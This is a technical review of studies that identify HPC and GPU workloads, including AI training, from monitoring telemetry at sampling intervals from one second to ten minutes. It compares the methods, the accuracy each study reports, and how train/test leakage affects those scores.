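- The N largest Fourier coefficients of the whole run. The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of cycles, and each coefficient gives the size and timing of one cycle.

They compressed each version with principal component analysis and classified it with a random forest, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a recording to the class of the recordings most similar to it. The best classifiers reached 95% or more with means or standard deviations from the whole run, and did almost as well with Fourier coefficients. The best result with consecutive readings was 90%, from the middle of the run.

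When the readings are consecutive, raising their number, N, from 100 to 1,000 keeps the sampling rate at about ten a second and lengthens the observation from about ten seconds to about 100. In the middle of a run, the top accuracy was 90% for both lengths. Once training is under way, ten seconds of readings seem to contain nearly everything that these classifiers could extract from 100 seconds. At the start of a run, accuracy depended strongly on N, probably because ten seconds often end before training begins, while 100 seconds usually include some of it.

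When N windows span the whole run, the observation time is fixed and N determines how coarse the averages are. For a ten-minute run, 100 windows last six seconds each and 1,000 windows last 0.6 seconds each. Accuracy was about the same for both. A six-second mean reduces a cycle near 1 Hz to at most about 5% of its height. A classifier given only such means has to rely on levels and slow changes, although window standard deviations would still show the size of fast swings.

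The fairest test of coverage compares 100 consecutive readings with 100 windows, since both give the classifier 700 numbers. The windows, which span the whole run, scored about five points higher. But each window's mean combines many readings, so it is also less noisy than a single reading. Using 100 individual readings spread evenly over the run would have shown how much of the gain came from coverage alone.

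The gain also looks smaller beside the earlier work. Weiss and colleagues compared their summaries with consecutive readings compressed into principal components, but Tang and colleagues had already reached 93.02% from the middle minute by using covariances. That is about two points below the result for the whole run, though the two studies used different sets of recordings and tuned their classifiers differently. For example, Tang and colleagues tried values up to 10 for the setting that controls how closely an SVM fits its training data, while Weiss and colleagues tried 200 and 300.

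The classifiers that used Fourier coefficients may have succeeded without recognizing the iteration cadence. The largest coefficient is often the constant term, which is the signal's mean. A slow change, such as the step from loading to full power, also produces large coefficients.

Dividing a whole run into equal parts may also reveal its length. If loading always takes one minute, it fills ten of the 100 windows in a ten-minute run but fewer than two in a one-hour run. Nobody can divide a live job this way, because its length is unknown until it ends. Weiss and colleagues name early classification as a subject for future research.

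### GPUs from the same job in training and test data

Researchers test a classifier on recordings that weren't used to train it. Both SuperCloud studies classified recordings from single GPUs, and the 19,481 recordings in the later study came from only 3,430 jobs. GPUs that train one network together largely work in sync, so their recordings can be nearly identical. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can label the second correctly by matching it to the first.

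*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this group leakage and recommends keeping all records from one source on the same side of the split. Neither SuperCloud paper describes doing this. Tang and colleagues report an 80/20 split, and Weiss and colleagues used a standard software routine that preserves class proportions but does not group recordings by job.

The overlap was probably extensive. In a random 80/20 split, if one recording from a two-GPU job is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. For a four-GPU job, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. At most 3,430 of the 19,481 recordings can come from single-GPU jobs, so at least 82% come from jobs with more than one GPU. If the split ignored jobs, at least about two thirds of the test recordings would be expected to have a recording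 from the same job in the training set.

How much this raised the scores is unknown. Exact copies have raised scores on other datasets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard time-series datasets and found test recordings in the training sets of 17. Removing the duplicates lowered a classifier's accuracy on several of those 17. Recordings from two GPUs are less alike than exact copies, but they share the network, its settings and the time of the run.

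The same problem occurs in other prediction tasks on computing jobs. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), which predicts whether a job's GPUs will be ready for work, keeps each machine's records together when splitting the data because a random split gives optimistic results. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) reports high scores on random splits, where the same users and applications appear in both the training and test data. On jobs from a later period, its tuned model explained only about 24% of the variation in running time.

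Leakage probably affects the absolute scores more than the gap between the first and middle minutes, since both sets contain several GPUs from the same jobs. But it could account for some of the middle minute's 2.5-point lead over random minutes. In the first-minute and middle-minute sets, windows from two GPUs in one job cover nearly the same 60 seconds. If Tang and colleagues drew a separate random point for each GPU, the random windows would usually cover different minutes and so be less alike.

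Researchers could split the data by job for testing, because the original files described by Samsi and colleagues include an anonymized job number for every GPU recording. They would need those files because the challenge's ready-made ones contain only the readings and class labels. The classifier would still be tested on new runs of familiar programs on the same cluster. A harder test would hold out entire configurations, such as a network trained on an unfamiliar dataset or with a different batch size.

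### Whether one reading a second would be enough

No published study appears to have lowered the sampling rate of the SuperCloud recordings and repeated the classification. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) mentions that students used the data to develop techniques for classifying workloads, but gives no accuracies. *Decode the Workload* (2025) found that faster sampling helped to distinguish types of job, but used records of CPU activity from other machines.

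Other researchers have used coarser versions of the SuperCloud data to forecast power demand. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) uses one-second data, and *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses one-minute averages. The second study found that changes in the number of GPUs in use explain only 31% of the variance in the cluster's five-minute power changes. The rest comes from changes within running jobs, so a good deal of the jobs' own behaviour is still visible at that scale, though it may not be enough to tell 26 networks apart.

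The covariance result gives some grounds for predicting the effect of a lower sampling rate. Keeping every ninth reading of a one-minute window would leave 60 readings, one a second. If each of the 28 sums were divided by the number of readings, the expected values would stay the same but the scatter would increase. For independent, normally distributed readings, the standard error of a variance would rise from about 6% of its value to 18%. The loss of precision should be smaller in practice, because readings a ninth of a second apart are often similar, so the original 540 were not equivalent to 540 independent measurements. Aliasing would do little harm, because the matrix ignores the order of the readings. The exception is a job that repeats almost exactly once a second, because its swing would seem to disappear.

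Averaging the readings over each second would reduce a 0.9 Hz swing to 11% of its original height. Variance depends on the square of the height, so only about 1% of the variance would remain. A random forest that relied on the size of such swings would lose most of the signal it used, but averaging would hardly affect one that relied on average power and memory use.

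## Supercomputer records taken every second to every ten minutes

Many supercomputers record their activity far less often than MIT's nine readings a second, but researchers have recognized programs from these records, sometimes almost without error. Much of this work dates from 2021 or earlier and covers programs that run on ordinary processors (CPUs), such as simulations of fluids and molecules, so its accuracies may not hold for GPU jobs.

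### Hundreds of signals from a whole run

Supercomputer operators often don't know what their users are running. A program file may have an uninformative name like "a.out", and two compilers can turn the same source code into very different files. In their 2018 paper *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues tried to identify programs by how they use the machine instead. They worked on Volta, a 52-node computer at Sandia National Laboratories with two CPUs per node. Its monitoring software reads 721 signals on every node once a second, covering memory, CPU time and network traffic.

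Taxonomist classifies a job after it finishes, discarding data from the first and last 40 seconds, when the program is starting up or shutting down. It reduces each signal to 11 statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, five percentiles, and two measures of the distribution's shape. This gives up to 7,931 numbers for each node. A separate random forest for each known program then tests whether the numbers fit that program. If no forest is at least 75% confident, Taxonomist labels the node "unknown".

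The known programs were 11 benchmarks and simplified scientific codes, each with three or four sets of input. When every program and input appeared in the training data, Taxonomist's F-score was 1.000. Ates and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the classes before combining them, which differs slightly from macro-F1. An older method that used only power readings scored 0.931. Taxonomist also did well when one input or one program was left out of the training data, although it tended to confuse BT and SP, two equation solvers that behave alike.

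They then tested it on cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and 58,366 jobs from Volta's ordinary users. It correctly marked almost all of them as unknown. Miners and unfamiliar scientific programs get the same label, so an operator looking for miners would still have to tell them apart.

The perfect score may be partly due to how the researchers split the data. They classified each node separately, and most runs used four nodes. If they split the data by node rather than by run, almost every test node came from a run that also had nodes in the training data, as probably happened with GPUs in the SuperCloud studies.

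None of the 11 statistics depends on the order of the readings, so Taxonomist recognizes programs by the level and spread of each signal rather than by how it changes over time. Keeping only one reading in ten would leave the expected mean and standard deviation unchanged, though the minimum and maximum would become less extreme. Ates and colleagues did not test this, but they did identify the most useful signal for each program. It was a memory signal for six of the 11 programs, a network signal for three and a CPU signal for two. Memory use often changes slowly, so a sparser record would probably preserve much of the information Taxonomist used.

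### One average from the second minute

Taxonomist can identify a program only after it has finished. Its creators suggested that the first few minutes might be enough. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) tested a much simpler method based on those early minutes, using a public portion of the same data. Their method needs no trained model because it looks up a program's measurements in a list of values that known programs have produced before.

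Their best signal counts the memory pages (small blocks of memory, usually four kilobytes each) that programs have mapped from files, including their own code and libraries. The lookup has five steps:

1. On each node, average the signal's readings from 60 to 120 seconds after the job starts.
2. Round the average to a fixed number of significant digits. For example, 1,358 becomes 1,360 with three digits and 1,400 with two. The researchers choose the number of digits using the training data.
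3. Combine the signal's name, the node's number, the time interval and the rounded average into a key.
4. Look up each node's key in the dictionary, which lists the programs and input sizes that produced it in training.
5. Return the program that matches on the most nodes. If there are no matches, return "unknown".

Suppose a job on four nodes has averages of 8,391, 8,312, 8,287 and 8,330 pages. Rounded to two significant digits, these become 8,400, 8,300, 8,300 and 8,300. In the example dictionary that Jakobsche and colleagues published, all four keys belong to a solver called LU, so the job is classified as LU. Rounding is essential because two runs of a program rarely produce exactly the same average. But too much rounding gives different programs the same key. With two digits, BT and SP had identical keys on all four nodes, and a third digit was needed to separate them.

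The dictionary scored 1.0 when every program and input size had appeared in training. At least four memory signals reached this score, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of one signal from the 562 in the public data. The dictionary classifies whole runs, so nodes from one run can't end up in both training and test data. Its high score therefore makes it less likely that such overlap explains Taxonomist's high scores on the same programs. The dictionary scored below 1.0 when all the test runs had an unfamiliar input size or came from an unfamiliar program.

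Jakobsche and colleagues tested only the interval from 60 to 120 seconds and left combinations of intervals for future work. They chose this interval to skip the unsettled start of a run, which also caused extra errors with MIT's GPU jobs. They didn't vary the sampling rate, but the method would probably work with far fewer readings because it reduces 60 readings to one average. A monitoring system that stored only one-minute means would supply the same number if its minutes began when the job did. If its minutes followed the clock, a mean might cover seconds 30 to 90 of the job and include part of the start-up.

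The test covered only 11 programs, all of them benchmarks or simplified codes on one CPU machine. A larger set would be a harder test. The keys in the published example range from 6,000 to 11,000 pages, which allows only 42 two-digit values. On a supercomputer with a hundred programs of similar size, many would share a value. More digits would create more values, but repeated runs of the same program would match less often.

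### Ten-second power averages on Summit

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had both CPUs and GPUs. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) explains that its monitoring system read each node once a second and condensed the readings into ten-second windows to keep the data manageable. In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues used a year of Summit's power readings from 2021 to sort jobs by how their power use changed over time.

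They replaced each node's one-second readings with ten-second means, then averaged these over all the nodes in a job to get one power curve per job. They cut each curve into four equal parts. Of the 186 features they calculated, ten describe the job's length or its mean and median power. The other 176 count rises and falls of different sizes, such as increases of 50 to 100 watts between neighbouring ten-second means. They divided these counts by the job's length so that longer jobs would not appear more variable just because they had more time to accumulate changes.

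These features describe slow changes, mostly between phases of a job. Ten-second means would almost erase an AI training job's one-second iterations.

The jobs had no labels for their power patterns, so the researchers created classes from the data. They used a neural network to compress each job's 186 features to ten numbers, then grouped jobs whose numbers were close together. About 60,000 of 200,000 jobs fell into 119 groups that were large and uniform enough to keep. They then trained a second neural network to assign jobs to these groups. It was 93% accurate with the first 17 groups and 86% accurate with all 119.

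The 86% measures agreement with groups derived from the same ten numbers that the classifier received. It doesn't show how often the classifier could name a program, and it leaves out the 70% of jobs that didn't fit a usable group. When trained on nine months of data, the classifier was 87% accurate over the following week and 92% over the following month, but 49% over the following three months. Karimi and colleagues added a test for unfamiliar patterns and planned to repeat the grouping every three or four months.

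### Ten-minute readings on Stampede

The sparsest records come from TACC_Stats, a monitoring tool developed at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By default, it takes readings at the start and end of each job and every ten minutes in between. *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Gallo, White and colleagues, 2015) used these records to recognize programs on the center's Stampede supercomputer. It averaged most signals over the whole job and all its nodes, and measured how much some signals differed between nodes.

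An SVM trained on 100,000 jobs correctly identified which of 20 programs was running in 97% of another 100,000 jobs. Always guessing VASP, the most common program, would have been right for 33% of the test jobs. The published error counts show that the classifier found 99% of VASP jobs but only 77% of those labelled Python. Its average recall across the 20 programs, weighted equally, was 93%.

Changes in a program's behavior over time contributed little to this result. A random forest reached about 90% accuracy with only five attributes: memory use, the variation in memory use between nodes, the share of CPU time spent on the operating system, and the average number of clock ticks per instruction and per request to the CPU's fastest cache. In preliminary tests, attributes that described changes over time did about as well as averages.

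Gallo and colleagues then tried the classifier on the 42% of the 1.68 million jobs whose programs they couldn't identify from file names or launch records. When they required a probability of about 80% to accept a label, the classifier could label at most about 20% of these jobs. Many probably ran custom programs that had never appeared in training, so the 97% applies only to jobs running one of the 20 familiar programs.

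The four sets of records differ in almost every respect, so their scores do not show the effect of the interval.

| Records | Interval | Time observed | Signals | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, Taxonomist | 1 s | Whole run except 40 s at each end | 721 per node | 11 programs | F-score 1.000 |
| Volta, fingerprint dictionary | 1 s, reduced to one mean | 60 to 120 s after the start | 1 per node | 11 programs | F-score 1.0 |
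| Summit | 10 s means | Whole run | Power | 119 power patterns | Accuracy 86% |
| Stampede, TACC_Stats | Start, end and every 10 min | Whole run | CPU, memory, network and storage use | 20 programs | Accuracy 97% |

### Short jobs leave few readings

A four-hour job leaves about 24 readings at ten-minute intervals, while a 95-second job has only a 16% chance of leaving even one.

A short job's average is also less precise, as with the one-minute clock readings at RWTH Aachen. Suppose the average CPU use of two programs differs by 15 percentage points, and each program's readings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A classifier could usually tell the programs apart from 24 independent readings, but it would often make mistakes if it had only three. Start-up also matters less in a long job, because two minutes of loading will affect at most one of the 24 readings.

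This limit affects counters less. Like a GPU's energy counter, a CPU's running totals of instructions and clock ticks give a true average from two readings, however short the job. This may be one reason TACC_Stats records worked so well. Memory use has no such total, and if a five-minute job starts at a random time, there is a 50% chance that TACC_Stats takes no reading while the program is running, leaving only the memory figures from just before and just after. Gallo and colleagues included every job longer than a minute but did not report accuracy by job length.

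*Analyzing Performance Properties Collected by the PerSyst Scalable HPC Monitoring Tool* (Brayford, Bernau and colleagues, 2020) examines two years of records from SuperMUC, a CPU-based supercomputer near Munich. Its monitoring program, PerSyst, collected data every ten minutes because one-second collection would have generated almost two terabytes a day. At ten-minute intervals, many runs were too short to produce more than a few readings. The table shows how many readings a run of median length would produce on average at different intervals.

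| Program | Median run | Every 1 s | Every 10 s | Every 30 s | Every 1 min | Every 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BQCD, particle physics | 95 s | 95 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| SeisSol, simulation of the Landers earthquake | 277 s | 277 | 28 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| GADGET, astrophysics (runs over 2,000 s) | 14,440 s | 14,440 | 1,444 | 481 | 241 | 24 |

The median BQCD run would also be too short for the methods tested on Volta. Taxonomist removes 40 seconds from each end, which would leave only 15 seconds, and the run would end before the fingerprint dictionary's two-minute mark.

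Brayford and colleagues wanted about 50 readings per run. They calculated that this would require sampling BQCD every two seconds and the two SeisSol earthquake simulations every 20 and 30 seconds, whereas long GADGET runs would yield 61 readings on average even at ten-minute intervals. They concluded that PerSyst should collect data at least every 30 seconds, though they doubted that a production system could sustain that rate.

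A reading every thirty seconds would still be too slow for many runs to reach Brayford and colleagues' target of 50 readings. They based the SeisSol intervals on the mean run time, which a few long runs had raised to 1,840 seconds for the Landers simulation. The median Landers run would need a reading every five or six seconds. The target is also a rule of thumb, since they didn't train a classifier or measure how accuracy changed with the number of readings.

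A few readings can be enough to tell two jobs apart when they differ greatly. Brayford and colleagues ran SeisSol once with compiler optimizations and once without. The unoptimized version made almost no use of the CPU's vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, so the two versions were easy to tell apart in records taken every ten minutes.

*KPIs-Based Clustering and Visualization of HPC jobs* (2023) grouped 9,006 jobs from a Spanish supercomputing centre using signals recorded every 60 to 120 seconds. At that rate, the median Landers run would produce two to five readings, enough to estimate a rough average but not to describe reliably how the signal changed.

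Recent studies often leave out short jobs. In *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series*, Gonthier, Teylo and colleagues (2026) studied how jobs read and write files, using records taken every second on a 192-node machine. They dropped jobs shorter than 30 seconds, which removed 47.4% of the total, so their results describe roughly the longer half of the machine's jobs. The short jobs probably used much less than half of its computing time, but an operator who wants to identify every job would need another method for them.

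Readings in the data may also be further apart than the interval set in the monitoring system. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), which looks for early signs of GPU faults, used a monitoring system set to collect readings every 60 seconds.

In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, the median interval between readings was 600 seconds after filtering and alignment, so each one-hour window in its baseline tests would contain about six readings.

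### Experiments that changed the resolution

*Decode the Workload*, presented at the CHEP physics computing conference and published in October 2025, compared several sampling rates on the same recordings, so differences between machines couldn't be mistaken for the effect of the rate. The researchers ran jobs on a five-node test cluster at Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia. Once a second, they recorded how each CPU thread divided its time between user programs, the operating system, waiting for storage and everything else.

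They first set the observation time to 100 seconds, long enough to contain one full period of the slowest strong cycle in the recordings (about 0.01 Hz). They then prepared the 100-second windows at different sampling intervals, with one second as the shortest, and compressed them with principal component analysis. The recordings covered five kinds of activity: a nuclear physics analysis, a parallel computing job, well-designed file writing, badly designed file writing, and idling.

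To measure how well these types separated, they used the silhouette score. For each recording, let a be its average distance from others of the same type and b its average distance from those of the nearest other type. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the overall result is the average over all recordings. A score near 1 means that the types are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The researchers repeated the calculation 30 times at each interval, using a different sample of recordings each time.

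Shorter intervals gave higher scores, and the researchers kept the one-second data for the rest of their work. They show the improvement in a graph but don't state its size. The silhouette scores they report as numbers, from 0.67 to 0.75, are for three neural networks that all used one-second data.

A higher silhouette score may not mean higher accuracy. If a classifier already separates two types perfectly, moving them further apart can't reduce its errors. The score may also have improved because a window with 100 readings averages out more noise than one with ten, rather than because faster sampling captured faster events. Still, this result is more direct evidence for faster sampling than any comparison between Volta, Summit and Stampede, since the jobs, signals and observation time stayed the same.

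Gonthier and colleagues tested resolution differently, by stretching or compressing every file-access record to the same number of points, whatever the job's length. With 300 points, a ten-minute job gets one every two seconds and a three-hour job gets one every 36 seconds. Using up to 700 points made little difference to the quality of their groups but increased processing time.

A fixed number of points per job may therefore work better than a fixed interval for grouping jobs by when they read and write during a run. Gonthier and colleagues simulated software that used the groups to decide which jobs should share a storage device. It reduced the slowdown from competing file access by up to 24%, compared with assigning devices in rotation. However, they warn that resampling every job to the same number of points hides how often a periodic job accesses its files. Two jobs that save a checkpoint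 every minute would look different if one ran for ten minutes and the other for three hours.

### GPU jobs in recent production records

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) classifies GPU jobs on a supercomputer in everyday use. It analyses 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025. Each of Perlmutter's GPU nodes has four A100 GPUs, and the monitoring system reads their activity counters every ten seconds. The study excludes jobs shorter than three minutes, so each remaining job has at least about 18 readings per GPU.

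They sorted jobs into two classes. A compute-bound job is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic, and a memory-bound job by how fast it can move data to and from its memory. For each reading, they estimated the arithmetic rate by multiplying the GPU's peak rate by the share of time its arithmetic units were active, and estimated the memory rate the same way. They then divided the arithmetic rate by the memory rate and compared the ratio with the GPU's balance point, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory rate. For a single type of arithmetic, the peak rates cancel out, so a reading counts as compute-bound if the arithmetic units were active for a larger share of the time than the memory was.

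By this rule, 81% of the jobs were memory-bound. The accuracy of this result could not be measured because the jobs had no independent labels. The ten-second interval can also change a job's class. Suppose a job alternates every second between heavy arithmetic, with the arithmetic units 80% active and the memory 10%, and heavy data movement, with the units 5% active and the memory 90%. If one-second averages lined up with these phases, half the readings would be compute-bound and half memory-bound. Ten-second averages would be 42.5% for the arithmetic units and 50% for the memory, so every reading would be memory-bound.

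Other recent work predicts a job's behaviour before it finishes, or before it starts. Cankur (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, used network readings from near the start of a run to predict whether it would be unusually slow compared with similar runs. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* used no telemetry. It sorted 1.5 million jobs into high and low power with 89% accuracy, using information such as the software named in each job's script. A telemetry classifier for the same two classes would have to beat 89% to be worth using for an operator who can read the scripts. An outside inspector who doesn't trust the owner could not rely on the scripts.

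Average power can also hide large differences between GPU jobs. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 programs, including language models and scientific simulations, in controlled tests rather than production records. They argue that no single average, median or peak can describe a program's power use. Instead, they took all readings above half of the GPU's rated power and calculated the share in each of a series of narrow power ranges. They grouped programs with similar shares and used the groups to predict how a program's power would change under different limits on the GPU's clock speed, with an average error of 4%.

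Like Taxonomist's statistics, these shares ignore the order of the readings, so they could still be estimated from less frequent readings but not from averaged ones. One of the programs, a materials simulation called LSMS, left an MI300X GPU near its idle power of about 170 watts most of the time, with occasional bursts above the rated maximum. If a GPU idled at 170 watts and jumped to 900 watts for a tenth of a second, its mean power over ten seconds would be only 177 watts.

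## Detecting AI training from one reading a second

In an experiment published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari found that five sets of sensor readings, taken one second apart, are enough to tell AI training from other GPU work about 98% of the time. Watching for up to two minutes improves this by less than a percentage point. Their classifier had to distinguish training from other jobs, including inference, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, whereas the SuperCloud classifiers only had to name the network that a job was training.

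### The recordings and the 166 features

Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock frequencies, and the rates of data transfer to and from the host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. The training runs included small image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

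The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. Disguised training is harder to detect, especially when the classifier has not learned from any examples of the same disguise. The main accuracy figures appear to include the disguised runs, since those figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs.

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into windows and calculated 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 come from calculating 13 statistics for each of the nine signals: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, four percentiles, two measures of range, the standard deviation relative to the mean, and two measures of the distribution's shape. Like Taxonomist's statistics, these don't depend on the order of the readings.

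Another 15 features are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds later. For n readings x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a lag of k readings is

r_k = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²,

where the upper sum runs over the n − k pairs of readings that are k apart. If power alternates between high and low every second, r₁ is close to −1 and r₂ close to +1. Rahman and Tajdari calculated autocorrelations for utilization, power and memory, each at lags of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the slope of memory use, the strength of any regular cycle in the power, and the share of time that the GPU was idle.

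A random forest of 400 trees then decided whether each window came from a training run.

### Why all windows of a run stay together

Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs at random into five groups, or folds, keeping all windows from one run in the same fold. They trained the forest on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeated this until every fold had been the test set, then averaged the five accuracies.

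The 30-second windows began every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. Keeping all windows from a run on the same side of the train-test split rules out the kind of leakage that probably affected the SuperCloud scores.

The 1,404 runs came from 162 distinct workloads, about nine runs each, so the training data usually contained other runs of the program being tested, though sometimes on a different GPU. In a stricter test, Rahman and Tajdari left out one workload at a time and trained the classifier on the others. This test used only undisguised runs, and the classifier averaged 97.6% on the left-out workload. The two tests used different sets of runs, but the result suggests that the classifier doesn't depend heavily on having seen the same program before.

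### Accuracy from five seconds to two minutes

Rahman and Tajdari repeated the test with nine window lengths. The table also shows how many pairs of readings each window provides for the longer autocorrelation lags.

| Window | Readings per signal | Pairs at lag 5 | Pairs at lag 10 | Pairs at lag 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.15% |
| 10 s | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 98.81% |
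| 15 s | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 98.2–99.0% |
| 20 s | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 98.2–99.0% |
| 30 s | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 98.21% |
| 45, 60, 90 and 120 s | 45–120 | 40–115 | 35–110 | 25–100 | 98.2–99.0% |

Scores across the window lengths range from 98.15% to 99.0%. That spread is about as large as the variation between folds at a single window length, which Rahman and Tajdari give as 0.84 points at 30 seconds. If that figure is the standard deviation across the five folds, the average score has a standard error of about 0.38 points. The difference between two window lengths then has a standard error of about 0.53 points, if their errors are independent. Chance could explain both the 0.06-point gap between five and 30 seconds and the 0.6 points by which the ten-second windows outscored the 30-second ones.

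The choice of classifier mattered more. At 30 seconds, logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.81%, more than eight points below the random forest.

Accuracy rose only from 98.15% at the shortest window length to 99.0% at the best, but this cut the share of misclassified windows by nearly half, from 1.85% to 1.0%, which could be useful. The experiment is too small to show whether the difference is real. Comparing the window lengths fold by fold would be more precise if they all used the same folds, because difficult runs would then affect every length alike.

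The variation in accuracy between folds may also help explain why longer windows didn't help more. At 30 seconds, there were 26,496 windows, or about 5,300 in each fold. If the errors were scattered among them at random, accuracy would vary by only about 0.18 points from fold to fold. If the classifier instead classified all of a run's windows correctly or all of them incorrectly, each fold would amount to about 280 independent cases, and accuracy would vary by about 0.79 points. The reported variation was 0.84 points, much closer to the second figure. Five folds give only a rough estimate of the variation, but most errors probably came from a small number of runs that the classifier misclassified in window after window. Longer windows would mostly add more of the same misleading readings from those runs.

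Clustered errors would also limit how much a monitor gains by combining windows. A GPU that never trains produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day. At the reported false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a monitor would flag about 88 of them. Five-second windows would allow an earlier alarm, but at the same rate the monitor would flag about 530 of 17,280 a day.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. With 30-second windows and a 3.06% false-alarm rate, this rule would produce fewer than one false alarm a day if the errors were independent. If the errors instead covered whole runs, an inference job that resembled training would set off the alarm and keep it on. Kimpson reports alarms per hour and the fraction of time spent in alarm, which together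 would distinguish these two cases.

### What five readings can contain

A five-second window contains 45 numbers, five for each signal, so many of the 166 features must repeat information found in others. With five readings and the usual way of calculating percentiles, the minimum, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and maximum are the readings sorted by size. The other eight statistics can be calculated from those five. The 117 statistics therefore describe which values occurred, but not their order.

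Five readings give very little information about timing. Nine of the 15 autocorrelations can't be calculated, because no two readings in the window are five or more seconds apart. The other six are imprecise. For five unrelated readings, the autocorrelation at a lag of one second averages −0.2 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 30 readings, the standard deviation falls to about 0.17. A Fourier transform of five readings can distinguish only two frequencies above zero, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz.

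The training cycle would not be visible in many windows. A GPU might draw 700 watts for 70% of each training iteration and 490 watts for the rest, completing 0.9 iterations a second. In one-second readings, this cycle appears to last ten seconds, so a window of five readings spans only four tenths of it. In 30% of windows, all five readings would fall in the high phase and show a constant 700 watts. If the sensor reported one-second averages, nearly every window would look flat.

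The classifier was still about as accurate with five readings as with 30. In most windows, it must therefore have relied on the levels of signals such as power, memory use and clock frequency, the spread of the readings, and the relations between signals. This agrees with the SuperCloud result, in which 28 numbers that didn't depend on the order of the readings worked as well as the full sequence.

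Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier on one GPU model and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre models, but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on data-centre GPUs. If the classifier relies on levels, that would explain the failure. A laptop GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory can't provide examples of jobs that use 100 gigabytes, and a power draw that means full load on the laptop might mean near-idle on a B200. When the classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the one left out, its accuracy on undisguised runs was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the B200.

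Levels are useful only if the sensors report them consistently. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 against a smart plug at the wall. Across 13 undisguised workloads, including an idle baseline, the best fit was

wall power = 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts.

Each extra watt the GPU reported therefore corresponded to about one extra watt at the wall, and the rest of the computer accounted for the constant. Individual readings typically differed from this line by 38 watts. The plug also took only one reading a second, so its readings couldn't be used to check how the sensor responded to faster changes.

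Timing can identify training when the signal is sampled fast enough to capture it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also used five-second recordings and reached 97% accuracy with features that don't depend on a signal's level. But their probe took ten million samples a second, so each recording held 50 million readings of one signal instead of five readings of each of nine signals. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also used high-frequency recordings and reports a distinctive temporal structure in GPU power during language-model training. A detector that learned this structure from Llama models recognized training of Qwen models, from a different family, as similar. It rated inference as less similar, but it also rated training of an image network as less similar, so it had learned a pattern specific to language-model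 training rather than to training in general.

A single power signal sampled once a second could not provide the same evidence. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation that a training cycle of about 1 Hz appears at a false frequency when sampled at that rate. Rahman and Tajdari's other eight signals probably make up for much of that loss.

### Information from before the window

Three of the 166 features may use more than five seconds of observation even when the window is five seconds long. Two give the change in memory use over the "first 30 s", in megabytes and as a percentage, and the third gives the time until memory use levels off. Rahman and Tajdari don't specify whether these times are measured from the start of the run or the start of the window.

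If the memory features are measured from the start of the run, a five-second window taken two minutes later still includes information about how the job loaded. The classifier would then use data from up to 35 seconds of the job, and an inspector who began watching midway through couldn't calculate the same features. If they are measured from the start of the window, they cover only those five seconds. In the middle of a run, the change in memory use would usually be close to zero, because PyTorch keeps the memory it has reserved. The second interpretation is more likely, because Rahman and Tajdari list these features among those they extract from each window.

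The three memory features may affect the results even though there are 166 features in total, because each branch of the random forest chooses from a random selection of only about 12. In about a fifth of cases, that selection includes at least one of the three. Removing them and repeating the five-second test would show how much they contribute. The same question applies to cumulative energy, which Rahman and Tajdari added while improving the classifier. If the count starts with the run, it reflects how long the job has been running as well as how much power it draws.

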